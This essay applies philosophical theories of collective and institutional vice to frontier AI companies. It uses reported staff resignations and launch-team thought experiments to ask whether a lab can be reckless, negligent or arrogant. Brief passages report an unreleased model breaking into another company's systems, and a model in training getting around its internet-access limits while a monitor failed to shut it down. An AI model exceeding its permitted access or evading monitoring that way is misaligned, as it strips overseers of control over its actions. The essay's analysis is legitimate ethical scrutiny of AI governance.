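# Institutional Vice and Collective Character in AI Companies

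## What it means to call a company reckless or arrogant

A collective vice is a stable bad disposition of a group, such as recklessness or dishonesty, for which people can criticise the group itself. When the group is an organisation with formal roles, rules and procedures, philosophers call it an institutional vice. People often describe companies in these terms. In *Corporate Vice*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins mentions "greedy" casinos, "ruthless" mining companies and "dishonest" tobacco companies. Philosophers disagree about whether such words are literally true of a company or just a loose way of talking about the people who work there. The disagreement matters in practice in the AI industry, where several employees have resigned in public and accused their former employers of taking too little care with a dangerous technology.

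David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", but wrote that the company "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models do not outgrow its ability to manage them safely. If Robinson is right about both his colleagues and the company, then something is wrong with OpenAI that is not wrong with the people he worked beside, and it is not obvious what that is.

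### Vices, bad acts and bad outcomes

A virtue or vice is a lasting tendency that shows across many situations. Collins, following a view that goes back to Aristotle, describes a vicious person as one who tends to act badly, for bad reasons, and with the wrong emotions and inclinations. Vice also involves what a person notices. A callous person fails to notice that others need help, feels little when told, and doesn't help them. Some theorists, such as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, whom Collins discusses, treat character as only a tendency to behave in certain ways. This narrower definition is easier to apply to a company, because it is much clearer how a company could have a pattern of conduct than how it could have a feeling. Collins keeps the broader definition, arguing that what employees notice and feel while doing their jobs can count as the company's own noticing and feeling.

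Because a vice is a disposition, one bad act does not establish it, any more than one lie makes a person a liar. A bad outcome is even weaker evidence, and a company can have acted recklessly even if things turned out well. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) recalls that Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found ignition very unlikely, but their report ended by calling for further work. The test went ahead in July 1945. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but their decision has to be judged by what those in charge knew at the time.

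Robinson's complaint does have the right form for a charge of vice, because it ties a single incident to OpenAI's normal way of working. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Robinson connects the break-in to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. If Robinson is right, failures will recur no matter who is on duty.

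Vices also differ in whether the fault lies in the agent's motives or skills, a distinction Miranda Fricker (2009) draws in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*. A research team whose members are determined to present their findings as proven, even if they must falsify data, has a bad motive. A night watch that spends its shift playing cards and joking may mean no harm, but it cannot do its job, and Fricker calls it negligent for that reason alone. In both cases, bad conduct is a sign of vice only if it comes from the motive or the lack of skill, rather than from a misunderstanding or an accident.

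### Recklessness, negligence and arrogance

Recklessness means knowingly taking a substantial risk that is not justified. Häggström's example is a taxi driver who sees a drawbridge beginning to rise and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. This is reckless because the driver knows the risk is large and saving five minutes cannot justify it. A driver who was looking at a phone and never noticed the bridge would instead be negligent, which means failing to notice or guard against a risk that one ought to have noticed. Crossing a street to buy bread also carries some chance of death, but nobody calls it reckless, because the chance is tiny and daily life would be impossible without such risks.

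Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew nearly this distinction on resigning in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote in a post quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). On Coxon's account, OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is closer to negligence, while Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well and race anyway, which is closer to recklessness. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, largely confirmed the description of Anthropic's staff, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The argument about Anthropic is therefore mostly about whether racing is justified, rather than whether its staff know the risks. The company's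 theory, as Coxon reports it, is that no rival would act as responsibly, so the world is safer with Anthropic in front. The taxi driver has no such excuse, and much of the dispute between critics and defenders of these companies is about whether it is a good one.

They also dispute how much risk is too much. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2 per cent chance of human extinction from AI development as a whole, given the other dangers AI might help to avert. Häggström thinks the present risk is far higher, well into double digits. He grants that others may contest this, but puts the burden of proof on the developers. He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one would fall below half by the thirty-fifth release.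 This matters for judging whether a company has a vice, because vices are habits, and a risk that someone might defend taking once can be indefensible when taken repeatedly.

Critics do not always use the word so strictly. In July 2025 Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of safety reporting from Elon Musk's company xAI "reckless", as Fortune (2025) reported. Marks also wondered aloud which tests xAI had run on its Grok 4 model, and whether it had run them properly. But if outsiders could not tell what xAI had looked for, they could not tell whether it had seen a risk and gone ahead or had never looked. The first would be recklessness and the second negligence. (Marks worked for a competitor, which is a reason to check the charge, though no reason to dismiss it.)

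A working definition of arrogance is a settled tendency to overrate one's own knowledge or ability and to discount people who could correct that overrating. A driver who has worked in one city for thirty years and ignores the satellite navigation there probably has good reason to be confident. The same driver is arrogant if, on a first visit to another city, they wave away directions from a passenger who lives there. The driver may feel equally sure in both cities, but in the second they have less evidence for their confidence and dismiss someone who knows better.

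Robinson's essay makes a similar charge. As the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 summarises it in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), Silicon Valley owes its success to extreme confidence, while dangerous technology requires humility. In three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson never met a colleague with a background in aviation safety, nuclear safety or the control of risk in financial systems. Robinson wrote of building in layers of backup and planning slowly that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do". This is suggestive, but it rests on one person's acquaintance with a large staff, and a company can consult experts it does not employ. The charge would be stronger if OpenAI had heard from such experts and dismissed what they said.

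### Three readings of a sentence about a group

Fricker points out that a sentence about an organised group can be about the individuals in it, the collective they form, or the formal structure they work within. For example, "the child protection service is negligent" may mean that particular people are negligent, such as a manager or a social worker with sole charge of a family. It may mean that a team jointly responsible for sharing information has failed to share it. Or it may mean that the procedures are bad, because they don't ensure that someone takes over a sick colleague's cases.

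"The lab is reckless" is ambiguous in the same way. As a statement about individuals, it is true if enough of the staff, or the ones with enough power, knowingly take large and unjustified risks. Robinson's kind words about colleagues are evidence against the claim in this sense. So is *Openness on OpenAI*, in which Aaronson, who spent two years working with OpenAI, recalls never finding "a smoke-filled room" where people laughed at those who take safety seriously. He admits that he mostly met people who cared about safety. But sincere worry does not clear anyone of recklessness, because a reckless person has to be aware of the risk. Nolan reports Marks as saying that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which is evidence that the people who make the decisions are aware of the risk.

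On the collective reading, calling a company reckless means that people who act together take unjustified risks together. For example, each member of a launch committee might privately want another month of testing but go along with the committee's settled practice of working back from the launch date. Robinson's complaint fits this reading best. Robinson praises the individuals and led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, the company's formal rules for handling dangerous capabilities, so the written rules would be an odd main target. Robinson told Simon (2026) that the "culture is broken", in the interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

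On the structural reading, the fault lies in the company's rules. A lab might have no procedure for delaying a launch after a failed safety test. Fricker does not think this reading can be literally true, because procedures have no will and do not act, so they cannot deserve blame. In her view, an institution can have virtues or vices only through the people who work by its procedures. Collins holds that a structure can itself be vicious, for example by preventing transparency. Both agree that bad procedures matter a great deal, in Fricker's view because they encourage bad conduct.

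Philosophers have an older dispute about how a group's traits relate to those of its members. A summative account holds that a group has a trait only if enough of its members have it. A non-summative account holds that a group can have a trait its members lack, or lack one they all have. Fricker takes an example from the philosopher Reza Lahroodi: the members of a church committee are each open-minded about gay rights, but in meetings they keep quiet for fear of one another and of the church authorities, and the committee is closed-minded. A defender of the summative account can reply that each member does behave closed-mindedly in the meeting, and that the committee's closed-mindedness is simply the sum of that behaviour. Collins gives an example that is harder for the summative account to explain. One employee is forgetful at work, another miserly and a third selfish, and the company's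 procedures combine these failings so that it treats people callously, although none of the three is callous. Those who accept group traits also disagree about what they consist of. Fricker builds on joint commitment, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's term for people openly binding themselves together to do or hold something as a body, while Collins looks to a company's structures, procedures and culture.

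### The companies and the people who decide

The companies discussed here are the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They expose other people to risk chiefly through their decisions about whether to train a more powerful model and whether to release it. Before release, staff also decide what a model may do during testing. This decision matters too, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened before any release.

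The companies largely write their own rules for these decisions. Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Häggström describes it, staff rated a model's dangerous capabilities in four areas, including cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, on a scale from low to critical. The model's overall rating was the worst of the four, and it limited what OpenAI could do with the model. Such rules can constrain a company. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a model in the week of Robinson's resignation, after it failed the company's own safety tests. But the people bound by the rules can also rewrite them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, complains that because the United States lacks independent review, release decisions rest with "CEOs with enormous financial conflicts of interest". Boards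 of directors have varying power to overrule the chief executives.

### What hangs on the answer

Blame is the most obvious thing at stake, and confusion about who is being blamed can derail a public debate. In 1999 an official inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager, found London's Metropolitan Police "institutionally racist". The inquiry meant a collective failure to serve people properly because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin, which it carefully distinguished from racist attitudes in individual officers. The head of the force had feared the public would take the phrase to mean that most officers "go about their daily lives with racism in their minds". Fricker uses the case to show why the distinction matters outside philosophy. An engineer at OpenAI who hears the company called reckless may feel personally accused in the same way, and may reply that everyone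 on the team is careful, which can be true even if the company is reckless.

The answer also bears on whether a change of leadership would be enough. Collins remarks that people think Tesla is arrogant because they think Elon Musk is arrogant. Musk has so much influence at Tesla that his character may be good evidence of the company's, but the two are not the same, and finding out whether Tesla is arrogant requires examining Tesla itself. Collins compares a company's structure to a recipe that stays the same when the people change, including the chief executive. A new leader might change that structure, but one who only takes over the existing role may soon make the same decisions as before.

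What a company should repair after a failure depends on whether the fault lies with a person, a team or a procedure. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and they failed again. According to 爱范儿's account of the essay, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, as it was designed to. If one careless engineer caused the failure, training or dismissal might fix it. If a whole team had grown used to treating alarms as information rather than a reason to act, replacing that engineer would change little. If no procedure required anyone to test the shutdown, even a careful team could have missed the fault, and the company would need to write that procedure and give someone time to carry it out.

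## Character as a commitment shared by members

A team that habitually ignores alarms might just be several people who each ignore them. On the summative account, every group vice is like this. Fricker considers three kinds of counterexample in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, some more convincing than others.

### Three kinds of counterexample

The church committee in Lahroodi's *Collective Epistemic Virtues* (2007) is closed-minded only when it meets. Fricker compares the committee to a football team of uncompetitive people who start to care about winning when they play together for their local club. A defender of the summative account can give the same answer to both cases, because each footballer does compete on the pitch, even though this is out of character.

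Fricker thinks that the committee of an amateur dramatics society is a better example. Its members live nearby, and the society is a nuisance to them because it takes over the town hall and all the parking places every Thursday evening. As residents, they would not mind if it closed, but as committee members they have undertaken to help it survive, and they do so wholeheartedly. Fricker explains this with the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's idea of practical identities, the roles under which a person acts, such as parent, professional or friend. The footballers just happen to become competitive when they are together, whereas the committee members know that their role requires them to care about the society. Apart from that role they have no devotion to it, so the committee's devotion cannot be the sum of their personal attitudes.

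Lahroodi describes a similar case, in which two committees have the same members but different traits because they have different jobs. Five managers might be cautious as a safety committee and bold as a sales committee. Adding up their private traits would give the same answer for both. Examples like these defeat any account based only on members' private traits, but not one that adds up the traits members have in their roles, which some of Fricker's critics defend.

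In the third kind of example, the members of a debating society are all prejudiced, but in opposite directions, so their prejudices cancel out and the debate is neutral. Fricker calls this an invisible hand case. The members' prejudices explain the neutrality, but the neutrality is not the sum of those prejudices, so the summative account fails here too. Fricker denies that the society has the virtue of fairness, because virtuous conduct has to come from a good motive or a skill, and nobody in the society is trying to be fair. A jury that reached a balanced verdict this way would be lucky and deserve no credit. Likewise, when members' traits merely happen to combine badly, the group has only a "shadow" version of a vice and does not deserve blame.

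Fricker's reasoning also applies to Collins's example of a callous company with no callous employees. If the employees' other failings combine by chance, it implies that the company's callousness is not a real vice. Collins counts it as one and holds that the company's procedures are partly responsible for the result. The debating society raises the same issue if someone arranges its balance on purpose. Cordell (2017) notes in *Group Virtues* that the society's head could choose prejudiced speakers to get a lively and balanced debate. Cordell takes Fricker's point to be that there would still be no motive of neutrality anywhere in the group. In *Group Character*, however, de Rooij (2022) is open to calling such a society virtuous, as long as whoever selects the speakers has the authority to act for it and is carrying out its own aim of neutrality.

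### From joint commitment to virtue and vice

Fricker's account starts from Gilbert's idea of joint commitment. Suppose two people agree to go for a walk together. Each has openly shown that they are willing to walk with the other, and both know this. Gilbert says that they now form a "plural subject", meaning they have committed themselves to walking as a body. If one of them jumps on a passing bus, the other is entitled to an explanation. They can cancel the commitment only if both agree.

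Gilbert applies the same idea to belief. A group believes something when its members have openly accepted it together as the group's view, whatever they think in private. Byerly's *Group intellectual transparency* (2022) gives the example of a jury whose members each privately think the defendant is guilty but won't accept that as the jury's view, because a verdict needs stronger evidence than a private opinion does. The members pool their efforts and so behave consistently, as if they were one person, without needing a mysterious group mind.

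On Fricker's account, a group has a virtue when its members jointly commit to pursuing a good end because it is good, and achieve that end reliably over a reasonable period and in different situations. A research team, for example, might agree to run its experiments one more time to be sure of the results. If one member drops the work, the others will want to know why. If the team keeps this up, it is diligent, even if some members would settle for sloppier work on their own projects. A group has a vice when its members jointly commit to a bad end instead, as the researchers who are ready to falsify data do.

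For virtues that depend more on skill than on motive, Fricker drops the requirement that members pursue the end because it is good. Four soldiers on a night watch might stay alert by each facing a different direction. The watch is vigilant as long as this method works, even if they use it only because they were trained to. Soldiers who play cards all night are negligent because they never commit to vigilance. A group can therefore be negligent without having agreed on anything bad. An AI lab would neglect safety testing if the team responsible never took it on as a common task, even if nobody planned the neglect.

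### Passengers and stowaways

Fricker wants such an account partly because of the inquiry that found London's Metropolitan Police institutionally racist. Sir William Macpherson, who led it, criticised how officers treated Duwayne Brooks, who was with his friend Stephen Lawrence during the attack. They did not energetically follow up what Brooks told them, and nobody suggested taking him on a search of the area, although he knew where the attackers had last been. Fricker says the officers lacked testimonial justice, the virtue of judging what people say without prejudice about the speaker. An investigating team has this virtue if its members jointly commit to neutralising prejudice and reliably do so. An inquiry can find that a team lacks it without proving that any particular officer held racist views.

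Joint commitment fits some parts of what Macpherson described better than others. Fricker discusses a racist "canteen culture" of nicknames and jokes, in which officers take part openly and press others to join in. But Macpherson's definition of institutional racism also covers "unwitting prejudice" and thoughtlessness, which nobody openly commits to. Fricker could treat these as a lack of skill. Officers who never took on the shared task of correcting for prejudice would then resemble the soldiers who played cards.

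A joint commitment seems to need everyone's agreement, yet Fricker wants to say that a group can be fair or racist when most of its members are not. She argues that people can join a commitment without sharing the motive behind it. On an appointments committee, a few members who care about equal opportunities might persuade the rest to adopt fair methods. The rest don't much care and would not have adopted the methods on their own, but they go along with them. Fricker calls them passengers. A whole committee can even consist of passengers, if the institution has good procedures and the members follow them in the right spirit while grumbling about directives from above. Passengers deserve less credit than members who have the good motive themselves. By the same reasoning, people who merely go along with a bad aim deserve some blame, but less than those who promote it.

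A stowaway is a member who does not even go along with the group's commitment. Fricker therefore exempts an officer who refuses to join in the unit's racist jokes from the collective blame. She adds that refusing can take courage, because colleagues may ostracise the officer, and that it is sometimes the best a decent person can do in a bad institution.

Lahroodi worried about awareness, because people who jointly commit to something know that they have done so, but people often have virtues and vices without knowing it. A modest person, for example, may be unable to think "I am modest". Fricker replies that members need to know only what they have committed to. They need not think of it as a virtue or a vice, or realise how reliably they achieve it. De Rooij agrees, and points out that the church committee could see itself as loyal to church teaching without suspecting that it was being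 closed-minded.

### A launch team with private doubts

Suppose seven people at an AI company are responsible for releasing a new model. Each privately thinks the tests of its hacking ability need another month. At a planning meeting the project lead proposes 1 March, and everyone, including the lead, says the date is fine. They have now made a joint commitment to that date, although none of them privately favors it. Two weeks later, if one of them suggests a delay, the others can fairly complain that the team had agreed on a date.

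Agreeing on a date is not a vice, but it would start to look like recklessness if the team had committed to keeping the date whatever the tests found, and did the same at launch after launch. Recklessness also requires knowledge of the risk. On Gilbert's account of belief, if the members openly accepted that the testing was adequate, then the team believes it was adequate. Oddly, the team would then not be knowingly taking a risk, even though all seven members are.

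Byerly describes a related objection by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. A group lies when it asserts something it does not believe. If a group believed whatever its members openly accept together, it would believe its own public statements and could never lie. Lackey instead ties a group's belief to what enough of its decision-making members really believe, provided that their reasons do not conflict. On that view, the launch team believes that the model needs more testing. If it tells the public that the model is ready, it is lying, and if it releases the model, it does so knowing the risk. Fricker could accept this more sensible verdict, but would then need separate theories of what a group aims at and what it believes.

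Now suppose that an eighth member, a security tester, says at the meeting that she will not support the date. She is a stowaway and bears none of the blame. But because she does not share the commitment, strictly only the other seven are reckless, not the team as a whole. Fricker accepts this result for virtues, and it seems to follow for vices too. One objector can then prevent the team from counting as reckless without changing anything the team does. In a company with thousands of employees, someone will nearly always object, so on a strict reading hardly any company could be reckless.

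Collins thinks joint commitments are very rare in large companies. Many employees feel little connection to their employer or to each other, and few have openly committed themselves with their colleagues to anything, let alone to a character trait. If group character required joint commitments, it would be far rarer than people suppose. Others see more promise in Gilbert's theory. *Incorporating virtue*, a book chapter about banks, describes it as the view that corporate entities are collections of people who have jointly and openly committed themselves to certain goals.

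A defender of Fricker could reply that a commitment can come with the job, as it does on the appointments committee. But the members of that committee meet and know what the others have agreed to, while an engineer and an accountant at a large AI company may never have heard of each other. The account works best for a board, a safety committee or a launch team. To explain why a launch team's recklessness is also the company's, it would need an addition, such as a view about who has authority to act for the company.

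### Commitments and habits

A joint commitment may also be too easy to make and to undo. De Rooij imagines a tobacco company whose greedy executives, on the advice of a public relations firm, jointly commit it to honesty for its own sake. Each executive's only private reason for agreeing is that honesty is now good for business. If the company then acts honestly, it seems to count as honest on Fricker's account, although people normally acquire virtues through long practice. The executives can also drop the commitment as soon as honesty stops being profitable, provided they all agree.

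Fricker does require reliability over time, so the company would not become honest on the day of the meeting. In later work she adds that the members must commit to an ethos, a set of values firm enough to withstand the pressure to make a profit. De Rooij replies that if the ethos is itself just a joint commitment, the members can jointly cancel it too. The same problem arises for vices. The launch team could apparently stop being reckless in an afternoon by unanimously agreeing to be careful, but most people would not believe the team had changed until they saw how it handled the next few launches.

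Byerly and Byerly (2016), in *Collective Virtue*, agree with Fricker that groups have virtues of their own, and they extend her argument from collective belief. A cautious research team tends to believe the more modest of two claims that explain the data equally well. If Gilbert is right that a team's beliefs depend on what people accept as its members, then so do its tendencies to believe things, including its caution. This argument depends on Gilbert's theory of belief, which Lackey disputes, but their second argument does not. A cautious team can stay cautious when one member replaces another. It would still have avoided exaggerated claims if its members had been somewhat different, but it might well have made them if it had not been cautious. They conclude that the team's caution explains its conduct better than its particular members' traits do.

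Byerly and Byerly disagree with Fricker about what a collective virtue is. They think it is a disposition, and a person can commit to being careful without being disposed to be careful. A good record does not guarantee the disposition either. If a magician casts a protective spell every time a glass falls, the glass never breaks, but it is still fragile. Similarly, an AI lab might have a clean record only because outside testers caught every serious fault before release. Byerly and Byerly add that people often explain a team's good record by saying the team is cautious, which explains nothing if being cautious partly means having a good record. They also point out that virtue comes in degrees, whereas a person has either made a commitment or not. Fricker could answer that reliability comes in degrees, but Byerly and Byerly think how cautious a team is today depends on what it is like today,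 not on its conduct at other times.

They propose instead that a group has a virtue to the extent that its members are disposed, as members, to behave in the way typical of that virtue. Whether the launch team is reckless would then depend on what its members would do if a test went badly a week before the launch date. This account works better for the case of the security tester, since her refusal makes the team somewhat less reckless without clearing it completely. It also fits large companies, because people can have similar habits at work without making promises to each other. Collins agrees that if enough employees have a settled tendency in their jobs, the company will often have it too, although she thinks a company can also be vicious in other ways.

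### Consensus in place of commitment

Konzelmann Ziv (2012), in *Institutional virtue*, doubts that people can jointly commit to a character trait, since it is much less clear that they can agree to be brave than that they can agree to follow a rule. She also argues that institutions exist to carry out certain duties, so an institution that does its duty is only working as intended, and any virtue it has must show when it does more than its duty. But a joint commitment entitles members to rebuke anyone who fails to keep it, and nobody deserves a rebuke for failing to do more than their duty.

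Her example is the bravery of the Fukushima fire brigade in the face of radioactive contamination. She finds it hard to believe that the brigade could have consisted of cowards who were brave only in their role as firefighters. Without individuals willing to go beyond their duty, nobody would have done the work.

There are replies to both steps of the argument about duty. Byerly and Byerly point out that an institution can exist and fail at its task, so doing the task well can still deserve praise. De Rooij argues that the rebuke need not be moral. People can reproach themselves for abandoning a plan to exercise more, even though they had no duty to exercise. The argument also has much less force against vices, because a reckless company falls short of what it owes to others, and rebuking it for that is appropriate.

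Konzelmann Ziv replaces joint commitment with a model of consensus by the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner. Each person starts with an opinion and gives everyone in the group, themselves included, a weight for how far they trust that person's judgment. The weights each person gives add up to one. Everyone then replaces their opinion with the weighted average of all the opinions, and the process repeats.

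Suppose that a release manager wants no further testing and a safety tester wants eight more weeks. The manager gives the tester's opinion a weight of 0.1, while the tester gives the manager's 0.4. After one round, the manager wants 0.8 weeks and the tester 4.8. After two rounds they want 1.2 and 3.2 weeks, and if they continue they will converge on 1.6. This is closer to the manager's starting point because the tester gives the manager's opinion four times the weight that the manager gives the tester's. They end up sharing a view that neither began with and that is not a simple sum or average of their first opinions.

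Konzelmann Ziv suggests that the brigade's bravery formed in a similar way, as firefighters repeatedly worked together and judged how far they could rely on each other. The model shows how a group's trait could develop from its members' traits without being just their sum. But Lehrer and Wagner designed it for opinions, and people can agree on an estimate without sharing a motive. The manager and the tester could agree on 1.6 weeks and still want it for quite different reasons.

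### Cordell's alternative

Cordell accepts Fricker's description of the drama committee but rejects her conclusion. Fricker compares the committee with its members as private residents and finds that they lack its devotion to the society. Cordell thinks the right comparison is with the same people acting as committee members, each of whom is devoted. The committee's commitment is then just the commitments its members have in that role, even though these are about something social. A relay runner cannot commit to running a relay without teammates and the idea of a team event, but the commitment is still the runner's own. So if a group has a real virtue, it consists only in the attitudes and motives that individuals have as members. Good procedures can bring out those attitudes, but they are not virtues.

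Cordell also worries that talk of collective vice can hinder reform. To deal with sexism in a group, people need to know which rules are sexist, who keeps them in place, who resists them and who knowingly ignores them. Calling the whole group sexist can hide these differences. Fricker's account is less vulnerable to this objection because it distinguishes members who lead from those who go along and those who refuse.

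Baddorf and McKay (2024), in *A Theory of Collective Virtue*, doubt that joint commitment can cover every kind of group virtue, but they defend the idea of group virtue against Cordell. Many combinations of people and rules can produce the same trait, so they think it helps a group to decide what it wants to be like before working out how. They also argue that people who discover that they belong to a vicious group feel a horror they would not feel about a merely harmful system. That may well be true, but it is a reason to keep using the word "vice" for groups rather than evidence that groups literally have vices.

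Cordell and Fricker agree on more than it first appears. Both think that members' private attitudes do not settle a group's character, and both deny that a procedure can be vicious by itself. They could agree on every fact about the launch team, including what each person thought, what each said at the meeting and who objected. Fricker would say that the seven made one commitment, which none of them could cancel alone, and that blame falls first on them as a body and only then on each person. Cordell would say that they made seven commitments, and that no blame remains once each person has taken their share. The members' right to complain when someone backs out does not settle this disagreement, because Cordell allows that they commit to each other as well as to the date.

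Fricker and Cordell both have more trouble explaining staff turnover. Suppose all seven members leave over two years, and their replacements also keep every launch date whatever the test results. Fricker would have to say that each newcomer joined the old commitment, and Cordell that the job gave each newcomer the same attitudes. But the launch calendar, the bonus rules and what new staff learn in their first week may explain this better than anything the original seven agreed to.

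## Character as a feature of structures, procedures and ethos

A company's launch calendar and bonus scheme can stay in place after everyone who designed them has left. If its launches stay reckless no matter who works there, the recklessness may lie in how the company works rather than in anything its employees have agreed to. Philosophers who think so usually start from functionalism, the view that anything that functions as an agent is an agent, whatever it is made of.

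### A company that works as an agent

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation has an internal decision structure. De Rooij explains that this structure contains a chart of responsibilities, which determines who reports to whom, and rules for recognising when a decision is the corporation's own. For example, an AI company decides to release a model when a vice-president signs the release form after the required reviews, not when the same person tells a friend over dinner that the model is ready.

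Christian List and Philip Pettit built a fuller theory in *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an agent has states that function as beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be, and it can act on those desires in light of those beliefs. Even a thermostat just about qualifies, since it registers a room's temperature, has a target and switches on the heating. Neurons produce these states and actions in a person, while employees produce them in a company by sending memos, holding meetings and voting. A tobacco company, for example, aims to make a profit, has a view about what smokers will buy, and sells accordingly.

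The theory needs no group mind hovering above the staff. List and Pettit accept that a company's attitudes cannot change unless something changes in its members' attitudes or in the way the company combines them. But the way it combines them matters a great deal. Suppose four of a company's seven directors want to launch a model, while the chief executive and two others want to wait. Under majority voting, the company launches. If the board defers to the chief executive, or launches only when everyone agrees, it waits. The directors and their opinions are the same in each case, and only the rule differs. (Some rules can even commit a group to a view that none of its members holds.)

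Quite different people can also produce the same result. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and Collins relies on it to defend the idea of corporate vice. The company made callous by its forgetful, miserly and selfish employees could replace them with three callous people, and its customers might notice no difference. Collins infers that the company's callousness is not the same thing as whichever employee traits produce it, even in a company whose staff really are callous. A sceptic may find this too quick, since a wall could have had different bricks and still be nothing more than bricks and mortar. But even the sceptic has to include the mortar, which in a company is the way employees' work fits together. Someone who knows only what each employee is like cannot predict how the company will treat people.

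### Where a vice can sit

A company's structure, in Collins's sense, is its lines of reporting and delegation. Suppose a lab's safety team reports to the executive who has promised investors a launch date. The executive may be honest and the team brave, yet the arrangement makes bad news less likely to reach the board. Collins would say such a structure can be vicious whatever the people in it are like.

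Procedures are the methods by which a company forms views and makes decisions, such as votes, debates, consultations and commands. They can be authoritarian or officious despite the best efforts of the people who follow them. Baddorf and McKay borrow an example from the philosopher Kendy Hess, in which a company called ACME decides to make steel additives. One employee asks three departments for proposals. Another picks one and trims its cost. Others then adjust it to improve materials handling, raise efficiency, protect workers, use chemicals that are easier to buy, and cut costs again. Every change is sensible and every employee cares about the environment, but the finished production line steadily pollutes a river. Baddorf and McKay call ACME careless because its decision procedure never requires anyone to consider the river.

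Ethos is harder to identify than structures or procedures. It covers an organisation's unwritten norms, priorities and assumptions, including what staff treat as success and what they feel able to say in a meeting. The legal scholar Pamela Bucy looks for it in a company's hierarchy, goals, pay, compliance training and treatment of past offences. Collins thinks this list leaves out too much of what happens at lower levels of the company, and adds that companies regularly make themselves look better than they are, so outsiders can easily misjudge their ethos.

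Collins uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm to show how an ethos could be worse than the people who share it. A social norm exists when people prefer to follow a rule if most others follow it and think everyone should. Everyone in an office might stay until nine at night for this reason, even though they would all love to go home at six. They would be following a norm of ruthless ambition without being ruthless themselves. A norm against being the person who delays a launch could work the same way.

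Some philosophers argue that a company can have emotions even though it feels nothing, because what matters is what an emotion does. De Rooij describes an example by the philosopher Bryce Huebner, in which a ship's crew learns that the ship may run aground. Sailors watch the instruments more closely and engineers go where they might be needed, so the crew responds as a frightened person would, even if nobody aboard is afraid. This account is more useful for judging callousness than Collins's option of counting employees' feelings at work as the company's own. In this sense, a company shows concern if reports of harm reliably change what it does, and it can lack concern even if the staff who read the reports are upset.

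In *Three models for collective intellectual virtues* (2022), the philosopher Jeroen de Ridder distinguishes several ways these features combine with the staff's own traits. On his addition model, a team is creative because its members are. But creative people do not always make a creative team, for instance when they work for an organisation that cares mainly about proper procedure. On his interaction model, people produce a trait together that they might not have separately, because they spur each other on, their faults offset one another, or rules and culture steer them. One of his examples is the Mathematical Tables Project, which calculated the values of mathematical functions between 1938 and 1948. Mathematicians broke the calculations down into basic arithmetic and gave it to as many as 450 previously unemployed people. The project checked each result by six to eight different procedures,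 so it could be meticulous even if some of its workers were not.

De Ridder's last model, emergence, is more speculative and covers traits that only a group can have, such as being good at building understanding among members with very different lives. A matching vice might be a habit of passing problems between departments, which no single person could have. De Ridder leaves open whether any of these traits "really" belong to the group. But the models show that critics can mean different things by calling a lab careless, and that each meaning requires different evidence. Interviews with staff might establish carelessness by addition, but to establish the carelessness of ACME, an investigator would have to trace a decision from one person to the next.

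Inferring Tesla's arrogance from Elon Musk's requires the same care. On Collins's view, Musk as a private individual is a separate agent who influences Tesla. People often behave differently at work and at home, and a company of liars could have rules that make lying at work impossible. But Collins counts what people do in their roles as the company's own actions, so Musk's arrogance as chief executive could be part of Tesla's, especially if Tesla's procedure for hard questions is to ask him. Relevant evidence would include whether engineers can overrule him and what happens to those who try. Tesla may be humbler than Musk if they often succeed, but it could stay arrogant long after he left if managers throughout the company have learned to dismiss correction.

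### Copying a human trait without a mind

Baddorf and McKay agree that groups have vices of their own, but they doubt that groups have minds, and so doubt that companies literally believe or want anything. Their theory, imitationism, is that a group has a virtue or vice when it has a "reasonably broad and stable" disposition that imitates a human one. A disposition is stable if it lasts and broad if it shows in a suitable range of situations. A generous charity, for example, does not give freely in one case and refuse for no reason in a similar one.

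The group's disposition must imitate the human trait in two ways. First, it must do the same job, or nearly the same. A brave organisation, for example, works out what to do in danger and then does it. Second, it must have similar content, or be about the same things, because courage involves an attitude towards danger and compassion involves concern for other people's welfare. Things without minds can have content. The written sentence "All men are mortal" is about mortality, and the Roman Catholic Church's official opposition to birth control explains much of what the Church does, much as a person's opposition would.

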